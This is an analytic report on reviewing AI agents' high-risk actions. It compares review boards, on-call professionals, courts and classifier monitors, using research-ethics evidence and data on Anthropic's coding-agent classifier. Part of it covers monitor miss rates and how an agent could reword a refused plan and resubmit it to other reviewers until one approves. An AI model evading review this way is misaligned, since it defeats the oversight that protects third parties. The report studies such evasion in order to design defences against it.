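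Anthropic also found that, in real work, users of Claude Code reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans that the agent submits. This supports showing a review board whole plans, but less strongly than it first appears, because a programmer may reject a safe plan simply because she prefers another design. About 62% of users have at some point turned off the checks or told the software not to ask again about commands.

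A further comparison covered sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Another model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want a good result. Customers who leave the agent to run for hours get more out of it, and Anthropic reports that business customers using the new mode submit about 25% more finished code changes. Some of the supporting tests involved outsiders. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied artificial attacks, and after Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic notes that the attacks are more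 malicious than ordinary work, so the 7% does not predict performance on real traffic.

The testers' 13.6% is not a general measure of human judgement. They worked in an artificial environment rather than on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A programmer about to lose a month's work would probably check more carefully. A review board member's situation would be even more different, because she would receive one prepared case at a time and know that her job was to look for harm. The experiment is most informative about the most common form of human oversight today, in which someone who wants to get on with other work receives a stream of small requests. It also compares the two only on dangerous commands. A reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the result needs to be read alongside a false alarm rate. The 0.4% from March comes from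 a different test of an earlier version.

Even Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves rather than leave them to the classifier. In March it wrote that the mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", which seems to include a water network.

### The question that the classifier answers

The classifier mainly decides whether the user authorised an action. Its instructions treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A review board would also have to judge the risk to other people, which the classifier takes into account only indirectly.

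The classifier has more than 20 default rules, including a group about actions that affect others, such as changing shared resources or stopping work that the agent did not start. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user writes "cancel my job", and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. The classifier blocks the cancellation, partly because the job might belong to somebody else.

The same kind of reviewer would not protect Maria's sister in the holiday example. If Maria writes "cancel the whole reservation, all four seats", a classifier that looks for her consent would find it, and her sister would lose the seat. A rule against cancelling other people's travel would catch the case, but somebody would have to think of it first, and Anthropic allows users and their employers to adjust the rules. The ten-point scale the company used to grade harm in real sessions has a similar gap.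 Its top score is for irreversible harm to a whole company, such as a leak of all its source code. That is reasonable for a programming tool, but the scale does not cover harm to a patient left without water.

A designer could also ask a model the other question, by having it list everyone an action could hurt and how badly. A model might do this well, since it can draw on some information about both valves and kidneys. But the 89% figure does not show how well, because it measures the detection of commands that were dangerous by any standard.

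### Language models and research ethics applications

Several groups have tested language models on the paperwork of research ethics boards. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested three models on information sheets, the documents that tell people what a trial will involve before they join. The models answered 32 standard questions about each of six clinical trial applications, and two blinded reviewers scored the answers against the standards of Britain's Health Research Authority. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate than ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot, and found more departures from the guidance.

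In Japan, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on a simpler task. They examined whether the models could extract a study's aims, design, risks and benefits from its protocol and consent form, and do so consistently. They describe the work as a pilot for a tool to support ethical evaluation.

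*EthicAlly* (2025) describes a different prototype, which helps applicants in the social sciences and humanities find the problems that a committee would probably raise before they submit. An agent's principal could use a similar tool, and the board would receive better files. The principal would also learn what a successful file looks like and could tailor its own to win approval, which is a risk when the board depends on the file for most of what it knows.

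These are checks on documents. A document either has a paragraph about side effects or it doesn't, so a researcher can score the model's answer. Whether a trial's risks are reasonable has no agreed correct answer to score against. At best, researchers can compare the model's judgment with that of human boards, and a disagreement doesn't show which was wrong. The models in both tests are old, and current ones would very likely do better on the paperwork, but their judgments about risk would still be hard to score.

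The literature broadly accepts this division. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) collects findings that models can screen applications, flag breaches of guidelines and compare a case with earlier decisions, but that complex ethical decisions still need human expertise. In *Chat-IRB?*, a Spirit of Science Policy interview, a researcher suggests a more ambitious role, in which a specialised model could prompt a board to reconsider or give further reasons when it was about to depart from its own precedents. The members would still make the decision but would have to explain any departure.

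Critics doubt that the division would hold in practice. Zhao (2025), in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*, reports their worries that board members would rely too much on the models, that the models would perpetuate biases, and that commercial boards would put efficiency first. A member who receives a summary and a short list of minor faults may not read the protocol to look for others. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, which also covers animal research and biosafety committees, calls on research institutions and the US oversight agencies to decide how much of a review a committee may delegate, but does not answer the question itself.

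### Dividing the work

| Reviewer | Expertise | Speed | Cost | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel with lay members | Broad, but with little time for each case | Days or weeks, less for a small committee | High: $82,500 a meeting at Axon's rates | Good, especially if the people at risk have a seat |
| Professional on call | Deep in one field | Minutes or hours | Low with many cases, high with few | Rests on a licence and on whom the professional serves |
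| Judge or independent authority | Good at weighing evidence and rights, weak on technical detail | Probably hours or days, though urgent action may come first | High, and courts have little time to spare | Strong, since the law gives the office its power |
| AI model | Wide, but tested mainly on computer commands and documents | Seconds | Very low | Weak: it cannot answer for a mistake |

Using the model as a first filter that passes only doubtful cases to people would save time and money, but it could let through more seriously harmful plans than review by the board alone. Suppose the filter misses 17% of harmful plans and the board catches 60% of those it sees. Of every 100 harmful plans, 83 would reach the board, which would stop about 50, compared with 60 if it reviewed all 100.

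If the board instead sees every high-risk plan, and the model can also stop one, a harmful plan goes ahead only when both miss it. About 7 in 100 harmful plans would get through if the board's and the model's mistakes were unrelated. The true figure would be higher, since the people and the classifier in the August experiment tended to miss the same commands. The 60% is invented and the 17% comes from coding, so the comparison between the two arrangements is more informative than the exact numbers.

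An AI filter is still useful for small actions, which are too numerous for a panel to review. If a company's agents carry out a million actions a day, a model with a 0.4% false-alarm rate would wrongly stop 4,000 of them daily. That is tolerable if the agent can usually find another route, but a committee could not review that many. The agent would have to accept most refusals, and a few would go to a professional on call. Plans on the board's list of serious harms would go to the panel even if the model had not stopped them.

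For those plans, the safest rule is probably to let the model refuse or escalate but not approve. A wrong refusal delays the principal but can be reversed by a person, whereas a wrong approval may kill a patient. If the engineer, the panel's chair or the judge had approved the plan, the patient's family could hold that person to account. If the model had approved it, they would have to work out whether to blame the company that built it, the utility that installed it or the official who decided that it could take a person's place.

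## Keeping reviewers independent of the principal

An engineer who approves the closure of the water main may be accountable for her decision and still be the wrong person to make it, because any of several ties to the utility would give even an honest reviewer a reason to approve. The utility might pay her salary or have chosen her for the job. It might also be her only source of information about the case, or take the plan to a more lenient reviewer whenever she refuses.

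Research ethics boards have ties to the people whose studies they review. American rules address some of these ties and ignore others, so using the same rules for AI agents would leave the same gaps.

### Members' interests and the board's income

Both 45 CFR 46.107(d) and the FDA's rules bar reviewers with a conflicting interest (eCFR). The bar would apply, for example, to a member whose wife works for the company sponsoring the study, or to a close colleague of the researcher.

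The rule depends largely on members reporting their own conflicts. In a 2015 survey of academic board members cited by GAO, 20% of those with conflicts did not always disclose them, down from 45% in 2005. Among the same group in 2015, 32% did not always leave the room while the board discussed the study, and 25% had voted on a study in which they had a conflict. Only one of the 11 board operators in GAO's sample said it checked its members against a public register of payments from drug and device companies to doctors.

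Even if every member disclosed every conflict, a larger gap would remain, because the rule covers a board's members but not the organisation that runs it. GAO found that neither the Common Rule nor the FDA's rules require boards to manage the organisation's own conflicts. Suppose a company that runs a research board earns most of its income from one drug maker. If no member owns shares in the drug maker or knows anyone who works there, they may all vote on its studies, although they could all lose their places if the company lost that customer. A university board has a milder form of the same conflict, because the university wants the grant. The board must have at least one outside member, but that person need not be present when it votes.

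If a review board for AI agents adopted the rule unchanged, the water utility could set up, pay for and staff the board itself. The board would need only one outside member, and no member could have a personal stake in the closure.

### Boards that charge for review

Independent boards do not belong to any organisation that conducts or sponsors research. They usually charge the applicant a fee, and many are businesses. By GAO's count, independent boards make up only 2% of American boards, but the share of investigational drug research they review rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, when they overtook university boards. The pandemic may have exaggerated the later part of this rise, because it restricted research at universities and hospitals in 2020 and 2021. The figures also rely on information that investigators submit voluntarily.

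The number of independent boards fell while their share of the work grew. Private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, bought several boards and merged them. Two of the resulting companies, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the drug research that independent boards reviewed in 2021. That is about 44% of all the research in GAO's data.

Most of the 11 experts GAO consulted worried that the pursuit of profit or speed might make these boards less attentive to harm. Three thought that for-profit boards might be more inclined to approve a study, and to do it quickly, to satisfy a client. GAO could not test these opinions against results because there is no accepted measure of how well a board protects people.

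In *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* (2006), Emanuel argued that for-profit boards can provide high-quality review. Lemmens and Elliot replied that such boards have a conflict of interest, because their income comes from clients with a direct financial interest in approval. Other defenders of for-profit boards point out that people do not necessarily lose their judgement when they are paid.

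Defenders of commercial boards have some evidence. One of GAO's experts described the staff of private-equity-backed boards as well trained and well resourced, and officials at two boards without such backing said that these companies provide training for the whole industry. University boards, by contrast, rely mostly on unpaid members with other jobs. Commercial boards also try to separate reviewing from selling. Some forbid members to own shares in the company, keep sales staff out of board meetings, and prevent investors from seeing which studies the board is reviewing, since those investors may also own part of a study's sponsor. Ten of the 11 operators in GAO's sample, commercial or not, had some procedure for organisational conflicts of interest. But some of the experts said there is little evidence that such practices lead to more ethical decisions.

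A review board can lose money by refusing a case even if, as is usually pointed out, it collects its fee either way, because the applicant can take future cases elsewhere. Suppose a board charges $2,000 a case and a utility sends it 50 cases a year. If the board refuses one case, it still keeps the $2,000, but if the utility then moves to a competitor, the board loses $100,000 a year.

### The 2009 test

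GAO had earlier tested whether a bad study could get past commercial boards. In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) told Congress how GAO investigators invented a medical device company whose only premises were a mailbox. They gave it a fictitious researcher with a forged medical licence and a device to be placed inside women's bodies after surgery. The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* reports that they based the device, called Adhesiabloc, on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn from the market because of adverse events. They sent the study to three independent boards, chosen partly because their initial paperwork looked less burdensome than other boards'.

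| Board | What it asked for | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| Board 1 | Simpler wording in the consent form | Approved the study by seven votes to none; its minutes called the device "probably very safe" |
| Board 2 | The results of the animal tests that the protocol mentioned | Did not approve; an employee called the protocol "junk", and the manager feared infection |
| Board 3 | The diagram for recording incisions, and details of times and places | Voted unanimously to reject, according to a member, who called it the riskiest thing he had seen there |

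The investigators withdrew the study from the second and third boards because they did not have the expertise to answer the questions.

Board 1 had accepted a false statement that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. A search of the FDA's online database would have exposed it. The board also approved the study without seeing any proof of the animal tests. *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (Koustas, 2009) identifies the board as Coast IRB of Colorado Springs. After the FDA found several violations, Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies, and it soon closed.

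Coast accused GAO of mail and wire fraud, according to Medical Device Daily, and complained that the investigators had forged a Virginia medical licence when it asked for proof that the researcher had one. The complaint about the licence is reasonable, since none of the three boards questioned the forgery, whose number was in a format similar to the state's real ones. But the forgery does not excuse Coast's failure to look up the FDA clearance or to ask for the animal results, as Board 2 did.

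The test covered only three boards, picked for their light paperwork, so it cannot show how often commercial boards approve dangerous studies. It is better evidence against the simple theory that fees buy approval, because two of the three boards rejected the study even though they depended on the same kind of income. But a real company would have needed only one approval, so it could have ignored the two boards that saw the danger and started operating on patients with the third board's permission.

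In a separate part of the test, the investigators set up a fake board with no medical expertise and advertised it with the slogan "Fast Approval!". A real company sent it a request to add a clinic to ongoing trials that involved invasive surgery, and five more companies made inquiries. The company that sent the request was ready to entrust its patients' safety to a board it had apparently not checked, though Kutz does not claim that any of the companies wanted a lax reviewer.

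### Trying another board

Even good reviewers can fail to stop a harmful plan if the principal can take it to another board after a refusal. In the water-main example, the board caught 60% of harmful plans, so such a plan had a 40% chance of approval. If the utility could take a refused plan to a second and third board of the same quality, and the boards' mistakes were unrelated, the chance that at least one would approve it would rise to 78%, or to 92% with five boards. Real boards would tend to miss the same things, so the increase would be smaller, but it would always favour the principal.

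Shopping for a review board takes a drug company some effort, because each board has its own forms and may ask for changes. An AI agent could fill in ten sets of forms in a few minutes and reword the plan after each refusal. It might do so without being told to evade review, because it treats a refusal as a failed step and looks for another way to finish the job. Anthropic's classifier is designed to prompt the agent to find a safer route after a refusal, which is sensible as long as the same reviewer judges the new route and it is a different action.

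Consolidation among review companies has mixed effects. When two companies do most of the reviewing, an applicant has fewer places to go, and each company can better afford to lose a customer. But the two still compete for the same clients, and a lapse in one company's standards affects a large share of all research.

### Boards that a company appoints

Technology companies have set up ethics boards whose members they do not employ and whose income does not depend on the number of approvals. These boards can still depend on the company for their existence.

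In March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics. More than two thousand employees petitioned against one member, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it. The council failed because of how it was appointed. Google had chosen all the members itself, and neither its staff nor the public had any reason to accept the choice. Google was not silencing a critic, since the council had not yet met. But the case also showed how easily a company can abolish a board that has no legal basis outside the company.

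Axon's board lasted longer and had some influence. In 2019 it advised the company not to put face recognition on police body cameras, and Axon followed the advice. In 2022 a majority voted against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to develop such drones for schools. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

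The resignations may have contributed to the pause, but they also left Axon without most of its board. Members can resign only once, and doing so is effective only over something important enough to attract the press. A reviewer who handles several closures a week cannot resign over one of them. Independence can also fail unnoticed if a company appoints people who already agree with it, because there are then no disputes for outsiders to learn about.

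### The third-party test

In a case about telephone records, the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), set a stricter standard than the research rule. CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-746/18 H. K. v Prokuratuur* (2021) concerns a woman convicted in Estonia of theft and other offences, partly on evidence from her telephone data. Estonia's public prosecutor's office, the Prokuratuur, had authorised investigators to obtain the data, and Estonia's supreme court asked the CJEU whether the office was independent enough to do that.

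A court or an independent administrative body must authorise access beforehand, and it must be a third party in relation to the authority that asks. In criminal cases, the reviewer must therefore not be involved in the investigation and must be neutral between the two sides. The prosecutor's office does not qualify, because it directs the investigation and may later argue the case against the suspect at trial.

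Estonian law required the office to act independently and to weigh evidence in the suspect's favour, but the CJEU held that these duties were not enough to make it a third party. The CJEU also held that a court could not make up for the missing review by checking afterwards, because a later check cannot prevent excessive access. Review may come after access only in cases of justified urgency, and then it must happen quickly.

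The research rule concerns whether an individual member has an interest in the project. The European test also covers the reviewer's institution and its role in the case. It governs public authorities' access to personal data and does not bind a private company whose agent closes a valve or cancels a flight, but it is useful for judging who could approve such actions.

Maria is the user, a travel company might operate the agent, and an AI company might have developed the model behind it. Maria plainly fails the test because she gave the instruction and saves the money. The travel company also fails. It runs the agent carrying out the task, much as the prosecutor's office runs the investigation, and it probably earns a commission on the booking. A promise to treat other passengers fairly would not make it independent. The water utility is both user and operator, so an engineer on its payroll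 could not be the reviewer. Engineers on a rota shared by a hundred utilities would depend less on any one of them, but all hundred would still prefer quick approvals.

The developer's independence is harder to judge. It has probably never heard of Maria's booking, and it has a strong reason to prevent scandals involving its agents. But it sells the agent, and customers may leave if the agent stops too often. A ruling that the agent's plan was dangerous would also reflect badly on the product. So the developer isn't neutral between Maria, who pays for the service, and her sister, who doesn't.

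A reviewer model made by the agent's own developer isn't independent either. Anthropic built both its coding agent and the classifier that checks it, wrote the classifier's default rules and decided how many misses to accept in return for fewer interruptions. Telling such a reviewer to be impartial, much as Estonian prosecutors have a duty to weigh both sides, might well improve its decisions but wouldn't make it a third party. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier protects it against persuasion, which is a separate danger. Two models from one company may also have learned from similar data, so the reviewer could overlook the same things as the agent.

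Buying the reviewer model from a rival developer would reduce that last risk. But the reviewer would still depend on the utility if the utility picked the model, wrote its instructions and could replace it with a more lenient one, so somebody outside the utility would have to make those decisions. Even then, a model might not be enough on its own. In a later case about online copyright infringement, C-470/21, the CJEU held that the prior review it required "cannot be entirely automated".

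Interested parties can still do some of the reviewing. Their conflict of interest usually pushes them towards approval, so their refusals deserve more trust than their approvals. The research rule that lets university officials stop a study, but not approve one the board has refused, follows the same logic. That logic also suits the developer's classifier. The conflict occasionally pushes towards refusal, for example if a travel company's agent refused to move Maria's booking to a competitor, so Maria would need some way to contest a refusal.

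The test's drawback is that it excludes the people who know most about the action, such as the utility's engineers, who understand its valves better than any outsider. They could still answer the reviewers' questions without voting, as members with a conflict of interest may in research ethics review.

### Remedies and their costs

No published scheme for reviewing AI agents appears to combine remedies for all these ties. Some of the remedies have precedents in proposals to reform research ethics boards, and others in how courts and regulators work.

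Pooled fees would break the link between a decision and the reviewer's income. In *A proposal regarding IRBs* (University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences), Green and Rosenfeld argue that both institutional and independent boards have stakeholders with an interest in the outcome, and that publicly funded, non-profit boards could reduce the pressure. For AI agents, a hundred utilities might each pay $20,000 a year into a fund, enough for 1,000 reviews at $2,000 each. But a careful utility that needs one review a year would subsidise one that needs thirty, and because extra reviews would be free, utilities would have no reason to hold back trivial cases. Charging for each case, with the money going to the fund and not to the reviewer, would solve both problems.

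Whoever controls the fund could still punish a strict board by cutting its budget. Public funding carries the same risk when the principal is a public body. The hypothetical utility belongs to a town, so a board funded by the town would be judging its own funder's plans. The money should therefore come from a higher level of government, or from a levy fixed by law for several years.

Random assignment would prevent principals from choosing a friendly board and reviewers from getting used to one client. Dreger, a critic of the present system, has proposed something similar for biomedical research. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Time to Nationalize IRBs?* describes her plan for national boards modeled on circuit courts, so that boards and applicants cannot easily form relationships.

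A board that took cases from every field would know less about each one. It might review a water main on Monday and a hospital database on Tuesday, and it would not remember that the same street had lost its water twice last winter. Assigning cases by draw among qualified boards only, with a shared record of past closures, would preserve most of the benefit of a draw, but it requires enough qualified boards. If only two kidney nurses in the region were willing to serve, the utility would soon know them both.

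The most direct way to prevent board shopping is a register of refusals. Every board would record each plan it refused and check the register before approving anything. In 2002 the FDA considered a weaker measure, requiring sponsors to tell a board about earlier reviews of the same study. It dropped the idea in 2006 because it concluded that shopping was not enough of a problem to justify a rule. That judgement may have been right for drug trials, but it would be a poor guide for agents that can submit a plan many times in an hour.

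The register would have to include withdrawn plans. In the 2009 test, GAO's investigators withdrew their study from two boards after the initial rejections, so a list of final refusals might have contained nothing for the third board to find. Someone would also have to decide when a reworded plan is still the same plan. For the water main, the register could match plans by the valves involved and the people at risk, whatever the agent called the job. Access would need to be restricted, because plans can contain commercial secrets and medical details. The hardest problem to avoid is that a second board may defer to the first, so that one mistaken refusal leads every board to refuse a harmless plan. The register should therefore include the first board's reasons along with its verdict.

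Fixed terms protect reviewers from losing their place after an unpopular decision. Members who served a single five-year term would not need to please whoever appoints them in order to be reappointed. But they would leave just as they became experienced, and a bad appointee would stay for years unless an outside authority could remove members for misconduct. Members might also hope for a job with one of the principals afterwards. A two-year ban on such jobs would help but would deter water engineers, most of whose possible employers are utilities. Fixed terms would not have protected Google's council, because Google closed the whole body. The board itself also needs a legal basis that the principals cannot remove.

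Published reasons would let outsiders see whether a board favours its customers. Research boards explain a refusal to the researcher but seldom to anyone else. Marginal Revolution's *Do we need IRBs for IRBs?* (2016) quotes Steven Joffe, a paediatric oncologist and bioethicist, who calls these boards "black boxes" that leave no public record of their decisions or deliberations. If a review board published its reasons, a journalist could notice, for example, that it had approved all 50 of one utility's closures and refused a third of everyone else's.

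If each decision takes two hours to write up at $100 an hour, publishing 1,000 decisions a year would cost $200,000. Publication can also expose the people whom the review protects. If a decision mentions three dialysis patients on a named street, their neighbours could easily work out who they are. And it would show principals, or their agents, which arguments succeed. A board could remove the street name and publish after a delay, but it can't hide its reasoning and still let people judge it.

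The five remedies reduce the pressure on reviewers but leave them dependent on the principal for information. A randomly chosen board with public money, fixed terms and published reasons could still have believed that the FDA had cleared Adhesiabloc unless someone checked the database. Part of the pooled fund should therefore pay for checking what the principal submits.

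## Inconsistent decisions

Two equally independent boards with the same accurate file may still disagree. Research ethics offers a way to see how much, because a study run at many hospitals has often needed approval from many boards.

### One protocol, many boards

*How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* (Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues, 2020) traced the approval of a single study of traumatic brain injury at 66 hospitals in 18 countries. Doctors would treat the patients as usual while researchers collected scans, blood samples and questionnaires. No board rejected the study, but they classified it differently. Boards in 14 countries called it observational, meaning that the researchers only watch. Those in France and Hungary called it interventional, those in the Netherlands called it observational with diagnostic interventions, and those in Serbia called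 it both observational and interventional. The boards apparently differed over whether the extra blood samples, scans and questionnaires were part of normal care.

Approval took a median of 114 days. It took one day in Serbia and Romania and 535 days at one British hospital. Another British hospital got approval in 58 days, although a single national committee had approved the study for all nine British hospitals and the local reviews mainly checked whether each hospital could run it. The 66 hospitals represent fewer than 66 separate judgements, because in five countries one central approval covered every hospital.

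*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) describes a simpler project, in which nurses at 14 American hospitals used a pocket card to record failures in their wards' routines. Twelve hospitals obtained approval through expedited review, and the full board discussed the project at the other two. The coordinating university's board had allowed verbal consent, but 12 hospitals had to get a signed form from each nurse. (The paper's abstract says 11, but its table lists 12.) One of the two exceptions had accepted the university's approval, so 12 of the 13 boards that judged for themselves were stricter about consent than the university's board.

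For *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* (2015), Kästner, Behre and colleagues sent two protocols to 35 ethics boards, 34 in Germany and one in Austria. One study screened children for a rare inherited disease, and the other tested a device for removing blood clots from stroke patients. No board objected to either. The median decision took 38.5 days. The paper's results section gives a range of 0 to 130 days, but its discussion section gives 0 to 139. Fifteen boards wanted changes to the consent documents. Of the 65 changes they requested, 23 concerned grammar or readability and only 2 concerned the risks of the intervention.

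No board in the three studies refused approval. The European boards in the brain-injury study and the mostly German boards in another differed widely in how long they took, while the American boards mostly agreed on the level of review and on written consent. The lack of refusals offers limited reassurance, because the research under review was mostly low-risk and, in the American and German cases, another board had already approved it.

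Committees also reach different verdicts on harder cases. The Health Research Authority (HRA), which coordinates 67 committees in England, sometimes sends one real application to many of them to compare their responses. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed two of these exercises. They also analysed a trial whose researchers submitted it to 12 committees without saying that they were also studying the committees.

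| Study under review | Committees | Approved, or willing to approve after changes or answers | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Sleep boxes for babies who share their parents' bed | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Feeding premature babies around blood transfusions | 12 | 9 | 3 |

In the first two exercises, the committees could not question the researchers, and some of those that refused might have changed their minds if they had been able to. In the third exercise they could, but three committees, a quarter of the total, still refused. All three refused because the trial would enrol babies unless their parents opted out, and two thought this was wrong for any randomised trial.

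### Why boards disagree

The main criterion is that a study's risks must be reasonable in relation to its benefits, but the rule gives no figure for either. *Why Do Research Ethics Committees Disagree with Each Other?* (Foster, 1995) describes the committees' work as balancing competing moral claims. Two review boards could agree that closing a water main carried a 2% chance of killing a patient, yet one could accept that risk and the other refuse it.

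Boards also interpret the same rule differently, as they did with the word "observational" in the brain-injury study. In the herbal medicine exercise, the committees disagreed about what counts as storing human tissue under British law. These disagreements are easier to settle because a regulator can publish a definition.

Local values account for some of the differences between countries, and Timmers and colleagues consider it neither feasible nor desirable to disregard those values. But the English committees still disagree, even though they share a national authority, the same procedures and a template listing ten topics to cover. Local values may explain their disagreements about opt-out consent, but they are a less plausible explanation for disagreements about punctuation.

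A board's decisions depend a great deal on which members are present. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* gives the small size of a board as one reason to expect some variability. The 15 committees that reviewed the herbal medicine study raised 130 different points, only eight of which came up in more than half the committees. Trace and Kolstoe suspect that many of the rest reflected the preferences of a committee or even of one member. Similarly, a review board's questions about the water main would depend on whether its members included a kidney nurse.

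Applicants suspect that committees also request changes for their own benefit. In *Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment*, a British clinician complains that committees feel they must always adjust leaflets and consent forms to "justify their regulatory position". The clinician has an obvious interest, but the complaint is consistent with the German boards' many grammar corrections.

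### Agreement about the actions of AI agents

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tried to measure directly how much reviewers disagree about AI agents' actions. A language model played three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Each labelled the same 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing a software package or deleting a folder.

The percentage of decisions on which reviewers agree overstates their consistency, because they would sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two reviewers each call half of all actions safe and half risky. If they labelled at random, they would still agree about half the time. A statistic called kappa measures the share of the gap between chance and perfect agreement that they cover. If they agree on 76% of actions, kappa is (76 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50), or 0.52. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1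 means complete agreement. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more reviewers.

Turan's three reviewers had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, which Turan calls moderate. The cautious and compliance reviewers agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.71, but the pragmatic reviewer reached only 0.47 with the compliance reviewer and 0.42 with the cautious one. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one 45, so replacing the pragmatic reviewer with the cautious one would raise the number of actions held for approval or blocked from 38 to 80.

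These personas are weak evidence about people, as Turan acknowledges. The model was told to be cautious in one role and pragmatic in another, so some of the disagreement came from the instructions. Real reviewers might disagree more, because they have different jobs, memories and fears, whereas the personas presumably drew on the same training. The measured disagreement could therefore be too high or too low. Turan also chose mostly difficult or ambiguous actions, on which reviewers would agree less than on routine ones. The personas judged whether a coding agent's action needed approval, which is a different question from whether a stranger should have to bear its risk.

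The study is still useful because it shows that the personas disagreed mainly over how much risk to tolerate. Giving them more facts might therefore have changed little.

### Whether inconsistency is a fault

If a case has one right answer, boards that disagree about it can't all be right. When nine committees accept a trial and three refuse it, at least three are wrong. If two boards disagree on 20% of cases, their error rates must add up to at least 20%. Good boards should therefore be consistent with one another, but boards that always agree may be making the same mistakes.

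Defenders of variation deny that there is always one right answer. Edwards, Ashcroft and Kirchin argued in 2004 that some differences between committees are reasonable moral disagreement. The refusals over opt-out consent look like an example. Some people think that parents of a very sick baby cannot meaningfully opt out, others think that a short opt-out form spares them a burden, and neither side has misunderstood the trial. McGuinness, in *Research ethics committees*, argues that inconsistent outcomes are not a sign of failure and that fair procedure matters most.

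Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan (2019), in *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?*, describe a dilemma. A board can follow fixed rules, which guarantee consistency but exclude many morally relevant facts, or it can use its discretion, which lets it consider those facts but produces inconsistent decisions. They compare research review with criminal sentencing and prefer discretion, with safeguards to limit the inconsistency. In the water-main case, a fixed rule against closures of more than four hours on any street with a dialysis patient would apply equally whether the patient was happy to visit a clinic for the day or too ill to travel.

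The opposite view treats review as a production process. *Are the criteria for approval sufficient to protect research participants* (2022), available on the website of the commercial review company WCG, holds that a good process gives much the same decision regardless of who is on the board, which meeting considers the protocol or where it falls on the agenda. A large company with standard procedures has reason to favor this definition of quality. But part of it is hard to dispute, since a protocol shouldn't be refused because it came up last, after four hours of discussion.

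It therefore helps to separate differences between boards from differences within one board. Two boards may decide differently because they hold different values, which each can explain. But a board is unreliable if it approves a plan in March and refuses the same plan in April, with no new facts and no change of mind that it can explain. None of the multi-board studies gave the same board the same file twice, so they cannot show how much of the variation in decisions comes from this unreliability.

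Applicants also have a claim to equal treatment. If two utilities propose identical closures and only one has to lay a bypass pipe, the other gains an advantage by luck. Third parties have a stronger claim, which applicants' complaints seldom mention. A dialysis patient in one town would be served by a bypass pipe while a patient in the next town would not. Neither had any say in which board heard the case, and moral pluralism is a poor justification for leaving the second patient without one.

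Variation between boards also gives applicants a reason to seek out a lenient one. Timmers and colleagues warn that researchers facing long delays might submit to boards they consider less strict. Applying again after a refusal would gain nothing if every board gave the same verdict, so the register of refusals proposed earlier addresses a problem created by inconsistency.

Discretion is easiest to justify when cases are rare and unlike one another, as trials often are. An AI agent may propose the same kind of action thousands of times, and a board that has thought carefully about the first has little reason to decide the fortieth differently. Discretion would still make sense for unusual plans and for setting general limits, but for repeated actions the applicants' and patients' argument for consistency is stronger.

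### One board of record

Using only one board is the simplest way to end disagreement between boards. Since January 2020, most federally funded American research at several sites has had to rely on a single board, according to *Pediatric specific challenges of the single institutional review board mandate*. One reason for the change was that separate boards gave variable and contradictory reviews of the same study, according to *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)*.

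Voluntary reliance had not worked well. Patel and colleagues' coordinating centre strongly encouraged all 14 hospitals to accept the university board's oversight, but only one did. In the German study, only four of the 35 boards accepted an earlier board's decision without reviewing the protocol again. Attitudes may now be more favourable in some places. In *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, a 2026 survey, only 21% of researchers and 31% of committee members wanted to keep separate reviews at every site, though respondents did not agree on what should replace them.

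The results of the American rule are disputed. *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* reports that many of the expected benefits have not appeared, that many people feel the rule has shifted the burden or even increased it, and that institutions lack the means to test whether studies now start sooner. *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* (2026) argues that the rule has failed and says that it doesn't cover industry trials that the FDA regulates. The FDA has proposed a similar requirement, but BioCentury's *Tracking FDA’s TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) lists it among the changes that still need formal rulemaking.

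That argument is mostly about paperwork and speed. Whether a single board makes better decisions is a separate question. Suppose, using this report's earlier invented figures, that a hundred utilities use the same agent, which proposes the same harmful kind of closure in every town, and that a board catches 60% of harmful plans. A hundred separate boards would let about 40 closures go ahead, while a single board would have a 60% chance of stopping them all and a 40% chance of letting them all through. The average harm is the same, but with a single board it all depends on one decision.

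A single board does have one large advantage, which is that it can afford a more thorough examination. A hundred reviews at $2,000 each cost $200,000, and a board that spent even half of that on one examination ought to catch more than 60%. It could hire a hydrologist, visit a dialysis clinic and test the agent on past closures, which no board could afford for a single street.

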